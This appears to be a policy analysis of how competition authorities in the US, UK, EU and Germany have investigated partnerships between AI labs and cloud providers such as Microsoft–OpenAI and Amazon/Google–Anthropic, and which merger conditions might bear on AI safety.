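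When the FTC investigates a suspected breach, it can instead issue civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas and can also compel testimony. The FTC has adopted a ten-year measure that makes these demands easier for its staff to issue in AI cases. Its antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which the press first reported in late 2024, is of this kind. Such an investigation can end in a remedy, but it is not public, and outsiders may learn nothing from it unless the FTC brings a case.

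### What the contracts contained

The companies supplied evidence until September 2024, and FTC staff summarised it in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The staff named a company where the fact was already public. Otherwise they blacked out the name or wrote "at least one partnership", so readers often can't tell which lab a term applies to.

According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. In return, the cloud providers received equity and a share of revenue, including revenue from the labs' own APIs. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights. Some internal documents raised the possibility of a provider eventually buying its partner outright.

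Much of the money that cloud providers invested came back to them as spending on their services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and at least $3 billion on Google's. The Google commitment was more than Google was publicly known to have invested. One provider noted that it faced little risk, because it could sell the computing capacity to someone else or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

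The labs also got computing power at a discount. The size of that discount matters because, in the model by Jensen and colleagues, reducing a very large discount can make the outcome less safe. FTC staff found that some discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, such as the roughly 56 per cent Google offered the public on some three-year contracts. But the FTC did not publish the figures and had not studied what other large customers negotiate privately.

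The providers' consultation and control rights varied. At least one contract let the provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Staff cautioned that the partners had used these rights to different extents.

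The clause most relevant to safety concerned the timing of releases. At least one lab had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those on its own API, so it couldn't launch a new model on its API first. Such a clause could delay a release if the cloud was not ready. It might also prevent a lab from first offering a model to a few of its own customers and watching for misuse.

The cloud providers learned a great deal about the labs they partnered with. Several partnerships gave them access to the lab's models, training methods or source code, sometimes with a right to commercialise them. Under at least one partnership, employees could work inside the other company, an arrangement one respondent called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one provider had the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Another tracked its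 partner's revenue weekly.

All three providers also train models, so this information can narrow the gap between a lab and a competitor. Narrower gaps reduce safety in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, so a partnership might have some of the same effect as an order to share data. But a partnership can also take a competitor out of the race. Executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on their own models when they had already invested in a lab.

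The FTC examined only three partnerships closely. In an April 2024 update to its review of foundation models, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few large technology companies. In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the French competition authority recommended more transparency about minority stakes, which often escape merger review.

### The commissioners' dispute

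FTC staff ended their report with "areas to watch". They suggested that providers might limit the computing power available to labs other than their partners, and quoted one provider that could not serve "a growing number of startups" in 2023. They also thought labs might find it hard to leave their partners. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. FTC staff also thought the information that providers received could give them an advantage over other companies.

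Two commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from this section. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation and told readers to skip it or to read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. Staff had conceded part of this point, writing that an analysis of the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. Such an analysis would need evidence from rivals or other companies outside the study, which staff did not have. Neither dissenter disputed the account of the contracts, so an official can rely on that account more than on the predictions.

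Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with Ferguson and proposed a later study of whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. The same kind of inquiry could show whether a contract affects a model's safeguards.

### Terms that have changed

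Most of the figures in the FTC's report are now out of date. OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) each announced new terms for their partnership. Anthropic disclosed many of its own terms in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The Anthropic figures in the table come from three accounts of that filing: Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

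| Term | FTC report, January 2025 | Latest disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's interest in OpenAI | $13.75 billion invested | About 27 per cent of the company (October 2025) |
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft only | Any cloud, but products normally ship first on Microsoft's |
| Amazon's interest in Anthropic | $8 billion invested | $18 billion invested, stake capped at 12 per cent |
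| Google's interest in Anthropic | $2.55 billion invested | $10 billion share option; can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets |
| Anthropic's commitment to Amazon | At least $4 billion | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 |
| Anthropic's commitment to Google | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft | Not studied | At least $44.9 billion |

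The share filing publicly disclosed, with the companies' names, the kind of terms that the FTC had to make anonymous. As late as June 2026, Fortune (2026) could report only outside estimates, which put Amazon's stake in Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens of per cent. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the 12 per cent cap. An official should therefore read a lab's securities filings before drafting an order.

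OpenAI's ties to Microsoft have loosened. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, while OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs to 2032, became non-exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. A source cited by Quartz (2026) put the share at 20 per cent.

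The April agreement also stopped tying the revenue payments to OpenAI's technical progress, which removed an awkward incentive. Under the October terms, the payments were to end once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. That finding would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

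Two of the October terms affect safety. One extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", and the other let OpenAI release open-weight models that meet "requisite capability criteria". The second term implies that a commercial contract had limited which weights outside researchers could get. OpenAI defined neither phrase in its announcement, and Microsoft mentioned neither in April. An authority could demand the contract to find out what the phrases mean and whether they still apply.

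Anthropic now buys from all three large clouds, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it plans its own data centres. But it owes the minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. It also relies on the clouds for sales, with their marketplaces bringing in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, so any pressure from a cloud partner would probably come through money rather than votes. Large fixed bills, and funding that may depend on revenue targets, give a lab a reason to release a model on schedule even if some tests are unfinished. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has done this.

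### Questions that would reveal safety practice

Several of the five requests in the FTC's 2024 order could have produced evidence about safety, even though the FTC did not ask how the labs tested their models.

The first request, for every agreement and side letter, would cover clauses such as the "safety guardrails" term. The second request, which came closest to release decisions, covered the partner's influence over launches, product development, access to products and the allocation of staff. A cloud provider's complaint about a delayed launch would therefore be relevant. But the FTC asked only for "documents sufficient to show" that influence, so a company could comply by producing documents that describe its normal practice and leaving out an awkward exchange of emails.

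The third request was for studies of the partnership's effects, including those on competition. Such studies would reveal safety practice only by chance. The fourth was for senior managers' documents on exclusivity and on any limits on the lab's freedom to give others access to its products. These could show whether a lab needs its partner's consent before it lets outsiders test a model. The fifth was for copies of what the company had given other governments in related inquiries. A broader version could cover what labs give to government bodies that test AI.

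The FTC has since used the same power, for a different purpose, to ask about safety in detail. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) went to companies that offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act like a friend or a character. The order required them to describe how they tested each product before release, including by red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). They also had to list the safeguards they had considered and rejected, with their reasons, and give the job title of whoever approved the release. The FTC could ask these questions because it enforces consumer protection law as well as competition law. It had not yet published its report in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026).

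An authority with only a competition mandate has to connect each question to competition. It could justify at least these three:

1. For each model released since January 2024, produce all communications in which the partner sought an earlier or later release date. State whether the company then changed the date or any test planned before release.
2. Identify every term that limits the company's freedom to give outside organisations, including independent evaluators, access to its models or their weights. List each occasion on which the company asked for the partner's consent, and the result.
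3. For each quarter, state how much computing power the company obtained from the partner, what it paid, and how it divided that power between serving customers, improving capabilities, testing before release and other safety research. Explain how the company defined each category.

The first question is about influence, which an authority has to understand before it can decide whether a partner controls a lab. It covers all communications because a sample could easily miss the important one. The second question is about exclusivity. A term that keeps out evaluators may also keep out rival clouds and business customers, so the authority has an ordinary competition-law reason to read it.

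The third question is the hardest to defend. The authority could argue that it needs the figures to judge whether discounts and minimum commitments affect the quality of what the lab sells, and that safety is part of quality. A lab might reply that its internal research budget is unrelated to its cloud contract. The authority's case would be stronger if documents already showed that the contract affected the budget, so it may be wise to ask this in a second round. The answers would provide some of the figures on safety spending that outsiders lack, although labs might define the categories differently.

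### Passing the answers to a safety regulator

Suppose the answers to the inquiry show that a lab cut short a dangerous-capability test after its cloud partner complained. The competition authority may have no power to act on that, and the law may prevent it from telling the body that could act.

The US FTC cannot publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It promised the five companies that it would aggregate or anonymise such material, and normally give ten days' notice before disclosing anything they had marked confidential. The FTC Act lets it share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies that certify they will keep it confidential and use it only for law enforcement. A state attorney general who enforces an AI safety law could probably qualify. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models, probably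 could not, because it does not enforce any law. Congressional committees can also obtain confidential material, but the FTC must tell the company about the request.

EU law restricts the use of the information as well as its disclosure. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may use what it collects in a competition inquiry only for the purpose for which it collected it. The Commission's own AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, therefore can't simply take the answers as evidence. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use the Commission's information as evidence, but could take it into account when deciding whether to open a case of their own. The same reasoning might allow the AI Office to send the lab a fresh request under its own AI Act power to demand documents. Information moves more easily in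 the other direction, because the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to report findings that may interest competition authorities.

In the UK, Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for the CMA's staff to disclose information about a business unless the Act provides a "gateway". One gateway allows disclosure that helps another body perform certain functions set out in legislation. It is unlikely to cover the AI Security Institute, which the government created inside a department without giving it functions of that kind. Another gateway allows the CMA to disclose information to help perform its own functions. The CMA could use it to show the Institute selected documents and get technical advice on a competition case, but the Institute would not be free to use them for its own work.

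The company's consent removes most of these obstacles. Competition authorities already ask companies for waivers so that they can discuss a case with their counterparts abroad, and an authority could ask for one that names a safety body. It should ask for the waiver when it sends its questions, because a lab has little reason to agree after giving embarrassing answers. If the lab refuses, the safety body can put the same questions to it directly, using the published report as a guide to what documents are likely to exist. This will produce answers only if the body can compel them itself or the lab chooses to cooperate.

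## Deciding whether a lab–cloud partnership can be reviewed as a merger

A competition authority can use merger control to change a partnership's contracts only if the partnership legally counts as a merger. To have jurisdiction in the UK, the CMA must establish that the deal involves an "enterprise", that control over that enterprise has changed, that the businesses are large enough, and that there is still time to act.

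The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) applies this test to the best-known partnership. The CMA invited comments on 8 December 2023 and decided on 5 March 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that it launched the formal inquiry only the day before the decision, so almost all of the 15 months passed before the statutory procedure began. Outsiders had less than four weeks at the start of that period to comment.

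### Finding an enterprise

An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and need not be a company. Microsoft and OpenAI plainly qualified. It was harder to decide whether an enterprise was involved when Microsoft took most of what it wanted from Inflection, a smaller lab, without buying it.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of its three founders. It also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise from Inflection and its shareholders not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft told the CMA that buying the whole company made no sense, because it already had its own chatbot and did not need Inflection's users or brand.

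The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) nevertheless treated the arrangement as the acquisition of an enterprise. AI models go out of date quickly without further development, so the CMA regarded the development team as the core of the business. The licence allowed that team to continue Inflection's product plans at Microsoft. The CMA added that a team with the relevant know-how might count as an enterprise even without other assets. The law firm Weil called this a significant expansion of how the CMA applies its powers, but does not expect every group hire to count.

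### Three levels of control

UK law recognises three levels of control over a company's "policy", which means its behaviour in the market, including its strategy and its ability to achieve its commercial aims.

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine the policy in practice without a majority of the votes.
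- **De jure control** is a controlling interest, normally more than half the votes.

The CMA can review a deal that brings an investor to any of these levels or moves it from a lower one to a higher one. Under its guidance, a holding of more than 25 per cent of the votes is likely to give material influence, and the CMA may examine holdings of 15 per cent or more. An investor can also gain influence through a supply contract or a loan. For AI partnerships, the CMA asks whether commitments to buy computing power, distribution agreements or joint development have made the lab so dependent on its partner that the partner can influence or control the lab's commercial behaviour.

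Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, when it invested its first $1 billion. The CMA agreed because of the size of the investment, Microsoft's supply of computing power and the companies' close working ties. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had such influence.

Microsoft's admission did it little harm, because the CMA can normally refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation only within four months. The CMA had not examined the 2019 investment because OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK at the time. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI, under which it invested another $10 billion. The CMA again took no action, reasoning that Microsoft probably already had material influence and that the new agreements had not changed Microsoft's position. By the time the CMA opened the case,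 it could establish jurisdiction only by showing that Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

### Altman's removal and return

The CMA's suspicion came from events in November 2023. On the 17th, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, giving Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab, and it then offered jobs to all OpenAI employees. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On the 21st, OpenAI announced that he would return and that most of the board would change.

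After reading both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events" when OpenAI dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Microsoft's role mattered because an investor that can reverse a chief executive's dismissal looks very much like one in control. The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, which then had very little direct contact with the directors. Microsoft learned about the proposed new board through Altman, and its views were not decisive. The CMA accepted that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but thought that he, his executives and the staff had each played an important part.

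The episode matters for safety even though it did not establish control. The non-profit board's power to dismiss the chief executive was a check on the company, and a commercial partner with no seat on the board helped defeat that check. Under UK merger law, a partner's power over a lab's oversight counts only as evidence of control over the lab's commercial policy.

### Money, computing power and technology

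Microsoft had few formal rights for a company that had invested more than $13 billion. It couldn't appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly those that any large investor would expect. But it had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA found instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence. The published decision omits most of the details because they are commercially confidential.

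Microsoft had stronger influence over OpenAI through computing power. It had been OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. OpenAI also had to host all its models and services on Microsoft's cloud, which made it harder to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA thought this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and might weaken OpenAI's incentive to act independently.

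Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still use it itself. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But when Apple proposed building ChatGPT into its devices, Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make the deal.

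Other evidence suggested that OpenAI was independent of Microsoft. OpenAI chose which models to develop, launched a business version of ChatGPT that competed for Microsoft's customers, and added features for Google Drive. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from investors, including Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. Its non-profit board grew from four members to ten, and Microsoft gave up the observer's seat it had briefly held.

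In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on computing power. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply new capacity became a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not provide. OpenAI could also build capacity with others, mainly for research and training, which allowed it to start the $100 billion Stargate data-centre project. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API.

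The CMA still concluded that Microsoft could use computing power to exert "a high degree of influence", but it no longer found enough evidence that Microsoft could determine OpenAI's policy. In explaining this, it singled out OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft's computing power. It did not say what it would have decided under the 2023 terms. It acknowledged that there was no "bright line" between a high level of material influence and de facto control, so a different official could reasonably have placed the boundary elsewhere.

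In its early submissions, OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it. The CMA also found that both companies' early statements about Microsoft's consent rights did not match internal documents. An authority investigating a lab's safety decisions should therefore ask about the lab's independence more than once, and compare the answers with documents written before the inquiry began.

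### Size and time limits

The CMA never reached the question of size in the OpenAI case. The UK thresholds changed on 1 January 2025, when the merger provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 came into force. A deal is now large enough if it meets any one of these conditions:

1. The business that the investor is acquiring has UK turnover of more than £100 million. The figure was previously £70 million.
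2. The two businesses together supply or buy at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK, the deal increases that share, and at least one of them has UK turnover of more than £10 million.
3. One of the businesses has at least a 33 per cent share of some product or service and UK turnover of more than £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK, such as customers there.

The Inflection case showed that the 25 per cent test is flexible. The CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. That made Microsoft's share large enough that any increase from Inflection's chatbot, Pi, would meet the test, and Pi added between 0 and 5 percentage points. A finding of influence in one partnership can therefore give the CMA jurisdiction over the same investor's next deal.

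Parliament added the new third condition to catch large firms that buy small ones in neighbouring markets before the two compete. It suits lab–cloud partnerships well, because a cloud provider with a third of the UK market could meet it even if the lab had very little UK revenue. But it changes only the size test, so the CMA would still have to show a change of control.

The CMA has four months to refer a completed deal, counted from completion or from the date when the "material facts" become public, whichever is later. This deadline has also proved flexible. Google's 2023 investments in Anthropic were widely reported, but the CMA did not send its first enquiry letter until June 2024. Weil explains that the CMA relied on a private side letter between Google and Anthropic, which it had found during its Amazon–Anthropic case and which Google and Anthropic had signed again in August 2024. Companies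 that want certainty about the deadline now have a reason to disclose side letters early.

### The CMA's other four cases

The CMA reviewed four more AI deals while the OpenAI case was open. None of them led to conditions.

| Deal | Deciding test | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral AI | Material influence | No jurisdiction | A very small investment, and no dependence on Microsoft for computing power or distribution |
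| Microsoft–Inflection | Enterprise, then 25 per cent share | Jurisdiction, but cleared | Staff and licence continued Inflection's business, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Size | No jurisdiction | Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the companies did not reach a 25 per cent share together |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | Material influence | No jurisdiction | Contracts for computing power and distribution were not exclusive |

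The Amazon result might be different today. If Amazon has a third of the UK cloud services market, which is plausible, the partnership would easily meet the new size condition, and the CMA would have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.

Exclusivity mattered most in the cases about influence. As Weil reads the Mistral decision, a contract that locks a lab into one supplier, or restricts how it sells its technology, could amount to material influence even without a large shareholding. Anthropic's use of three clouds therefore weighs against a finding of material influence, but its minimum payments to Amazon have grown so large that they might create a dependence the CMA did not have to consider in 2024.

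### Germany, the EU and the United States

German law also covers investments that give "competitively significant influence" without control. Since 2017, a deal priced above €400 million can meet its size test if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, announced in November 2023 that the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership was not subject to merger control. Like the CMA, it thought Microsoft had probably gained influence in 2019, but OpenAI had no substantial German operations then. It said it would look again if Microsoft increased its influence.

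The Bundeskartellamt reached a similar result on Inflection in November 2024. It considered the hiring and licensing deal a merger in principle, but Inflection had done too little business in Germany. Neither German case could go further because the lab's presence in the country was too small when the deal took place, although the lab already mattered to the industry.

Under EU law, the European Commission can review a deal only if an investor gains lasting "decisive influence" over a business. This test is stricter than the UK's material influence test and closer to its de facto control test. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, announced that Microsoft had not acquired such control over OpenAI. Under this test the Commission could not review most minority stakes that cloud providers hold in labs, however large the labs' revenues became.

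In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act generally requires a buyer to notify the FTC and the Justice Department, and then wait, before acquiring voting shares or assets above a certain value ($133.9 million in 2026). The Act sets no minimum percentage, so a small stake in a valuable lab can require a filing. But several common features of AI deals take them outside the rule:

- An investor needs no filing for non-voting shares until it converts them into voting ones. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no votes when the FTC studied them.
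- An investor in a limited liability company, which OpenAI's for-profit business was until 2025, has to file only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or of the assets if the company closes.
- A buyer can acquire up to 10 per cent of a company's votes without filing if it is a purely passive investor. A cloud provider that competes with the lab or helps to shape its decisions would find that hard to claim.
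- Hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence do not normally count as acquiring assets.

These exemptions excuse the buyer only from notifying the agencies of the deal in advance. Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits any acquisition of shares or assets, whatever its size, that may substantially lessen competition, and the agencies can challenge a deal years after it closes. US officials therefore have more freedom than the CMA to review an old investment. But they have to find out about it themselves, and a court will be reluctant to separate businesses that have worked together for years.

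### Referring small deals after *Illumina*

Turnover is a poor measure of an AI company's importance, because a start-up may have valuable technology before it has many customers. From 2021 the Commission tried to solve this problem by encouraging national authorities to refer deals that they could not review under their own laws. It relied on Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a national authority ask the Commission to examine a deal below the EU thresholds.

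In September 2024, the Court of Justice stopped national authorities that have their own merger thresholds from referring deals below those thresholds to the European Commission. The case concerned Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests. Seven authorities then withdrew their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. The Commission had regarded the arrangement as a merger, but without the referrals it had no jurisdiction.

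Some countries have since relied on "call-in" powers, which let an authority demand notification of a deal below the usual thresholds. The Italian authority can do this within six months of closing if it sees a concrete risk to competition and the deal meets certain other conditions, such as combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion. It used the power when Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers use AI chips more efficiently. Run:ai's revenues were negligible, according to EU Reporter, so the deal fell below the EU and Italian turnover thresholds. Italy referred the deal to the European Commission, which cleared it without conditions in December 2024.

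Nvidia is challenging the referral even though it won approval. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that this was the first Article 22 referral the Commission had accepted since *Illumina*. According to *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), Nvidia argues that a loosely defined power to call in deals after the event cannot replace a fixed threshold and leaves companies without legal certainty. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. Nvidia said at the hearing that the Commission's approach affected all its transactions (Boyce, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an 'unlawful attempt' to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*, 2026).

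On 16 December 2026, the EU's General Court is due to rule on Nvidia's challenge to an Article 22 referral. The European Commission has noted that the court already rejected the brewer Brasserie Nationale's challenge to another such referral. Luxembourg, which referred that deal, had no merger law of its own, so the judgment is a weak guide to whether call-in powers are enough to allow a referral. If Nvidia wins on its first ground, national authorities could still use those powers to review deals, but the Commission could no longer take such cases from them. A win on timing alone would only require authorities to act faster. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice.

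### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's planned purchase of the model hub Hugging Face raises fewer questions about control because Nvidia is buying the whole company. The $12.93 billion price is also far above the US filing threshold. Reuters reported on 28 October 2026 that the Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not what officials were asking (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*), so the account of their questions rests on Reuters' two unnamed sources.

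The inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, lists other deals that officials have examined, including those involving Run:ai and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Officials have also examined a deal in which Nvidia licensed technology from the chip start-up Groq and hired its engineers, which resembles Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection. They want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq's processors.

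Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Its spokesperson declined to discuss the inquiry, but said the department would continue to prioritise the development of superintelligence for the benefit of Americans.

Jurisdiction is less certain in Europe. Hugging Face's revenue is below the normal EU threshold, so the Commission would need a referral. The Run:ai judgment will affect whether Italy could make one using its call-in power. Germany might be a safer route because its referral wouldn't rely on a call-in power. The price is many times Germany's €400 million threshold, so the Bundeskartellamt would have jurisdiction and could refer the deal if Hugging Face has substantial operations there. In the UK, the CMA could probably use the new 33 per cent condition, given Nvidia's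 share of the market for AI chips.

### When an authority has no jurisdiction

Without jurisdiction, an authority cannot attach conditions to a deal. The CMA could not have required Microsoft to let outside evaluators test OpenAI's models on its cloud, or to stay out of decisions about when OpenAI released them, even if the CMA had found a competition reason to do so. It stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. An authority without jurisdiction to review a deal as a merger can still use its other powers, such as those under the rules on abuse of dominance, but it would have to start a new case and meet a different legal test.

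Companies can also change a deal while the authority is examining it. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat and loosened its exclusive rights during the CMA's investigation. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Open and shut*, thinks some changes may have been a response to the investigation. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to want more suppliers, and the shortage of computing power may have mattered more than the investigation.

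Such changes can help safety if they make it easier for a lab to resist pressure from its partner. But the companies choose what to give up, and they will start with votes, board seats and exclusivity, which count most in the legal test. For example, the 12 per cent cap on Amazon's stake in Anthropic is below the 15 per cent at which the CMA says it may examine a shareholding. There is no public evidence that the companies chose the figure for that reason.

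The terms that could most directly affect a lab's safety decisions may remain after such changes. A partner with no votes could still tie its funding to revenue targets, or require the lab to offer new models on its cloud as soon as the lab's own customers get them. Once the four months have passed, a partner that already has material influence in the UK can increase that influence without a new review, provided it stays below de facto control.

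## Choosing merger conditions that bear on safety

As of early December 2026, no competition authority appears to have imposed conditions on a partnership between an AI lab and a cloud provider. The British and European reviews and the FTC's study all ended without any. Officials have kept looking at the contracts, and PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* (2026) discusses whether such alliances lock up computing power, data and distribution. Anyone drafting a condition now has no direct precedent and has to borrow from other industries and from one US case in which the government tried to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies.

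A merger condition must cure a harm to competition that the deal would cause. If a problem would still exist even if the companies abandoned the deal, a merger condition is the wrong remedy for it.

### Computing power

When a lab agrees to use only one cloud, rival clouds lose a large customer and cannot offer the lab's models to their own customers. A competition authority could end the exclusivity because of this harm to competition alone. The lab could then more easily make decisions its partner dislikes, such as postponing a launch, and could put a model on a government's own secure system for testing.

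A lab that is free to use other clouds might get a smaller discount from its provider, because the provider may have given the discount in return for exclusivity. A smaller discount could make the race more dangerous, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Each additional cloud that holds a model's weights is also another place they could be stolen from, so the condition should let the lab refuse hosts with poor security.

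Changing cloud providers can take well over a year, as it seems to have done for OpenAI, so a second supplier is little help if the first can cut the lab off suddenly. An authority could therefore require a provider that withdraws from the partnership to keep supplying the lab for a fixed period. Otherwise the provider could use the threat of withdrawal to steer a lab that competes with it. The same guarantee protects a lab that holds back a model for safety reasons. The guarantee is hard to draft because chips improve quickly, and "equivalent capacity" may soon mean obsolete chips at an old price. It should not force a provider to keep running a model that a regulator has ordered off the market.

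### Votes, seats and information

A cloud provider that trains its own models has a reason to keep a partner lab from reaching the provider's customers. An authority can bar the provider from appointing directors or observers to the lab's board and from vetoing the lab's budgets, products or release dates, while leaving it the usual protections of a minority investor, such as a say over new share issues. This removes one way for the provider to put commercial pressure on the lab's safety decisions, but it may also remove a check on the lab, since an investor worried about its reputation might want more testing than the lab does.

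Limits on votes and board seats may also miss the real source of influence. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when it helped to bring Sam Altman back, but it supplied OpenAI's computing power. Such limits probably achieve little unless the lab can also buy computing power elsewhere.

Firewalls around sensitive information are more promising. A provider with the kind of access that FTC staff found can copy the lab's work, or compete less hard where it knows it is ahead. A firewall preserves the gaps between competitors, so it is one of the few competition remedies that should make the race safer. It also reduces the number of people who can leak the weights.

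But a badly drafted information wall would block safety warnings. The provider's security staff may be the first to notice an attack on the weights or a customer using the model for hacking. The lab may discover a dangerous flaw in a model that the provider is already selling. The condition needs an exception that lets named people who do not work on the provider's own models share this information.

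### A rival research programme

A provider that buys into a lab may stop developing models of its own. The European Commission addressed a similar risk of losing research when it reviewed the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont. In 2017 it cleared the merger on condition that DuPont sell much of its pesticide business, including its global research organisation. In AI, the equivalent would be to make the provider sell its model-development unit or keep funding it.

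This option has the worst predicted effect on safety because it keeps an extra competitor near the frontier. A second programme might produce safety methods that the first does not. But a company that has lost interest in its own models will probably spend as little on them as the condition allows, and safety research is easy to cut. If an authority chooses this condition anyway, it could require the provider to keep the whole programme as it stood before the deal, including the safety team.

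### The attempt to make Google sell its AI stakes

A forced sale ends the investor's influence over the lab and its financial interest in it. The only serious attempt to force such a sale on a frontier lab's investor came in a monopoly case rather than a merger review. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. That November the Justice Department and a group of states asked the court to make Google sell its interests in companies that controlled AI products, and to ban it from buying more.

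According to Mintz's *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments* (2025), the plaintiffs wanted Google to sell these investments because AI companies might enter the search market, and Google could use its stakes in them to protect its monopoly. The plaintiffs meant the proposal to cover Google's stake in Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *DOJ Proposal in Antitrust Case Aims to Undo Google-Anthropic Partnership*. Google replied that the proposal would discourage investment in AI.

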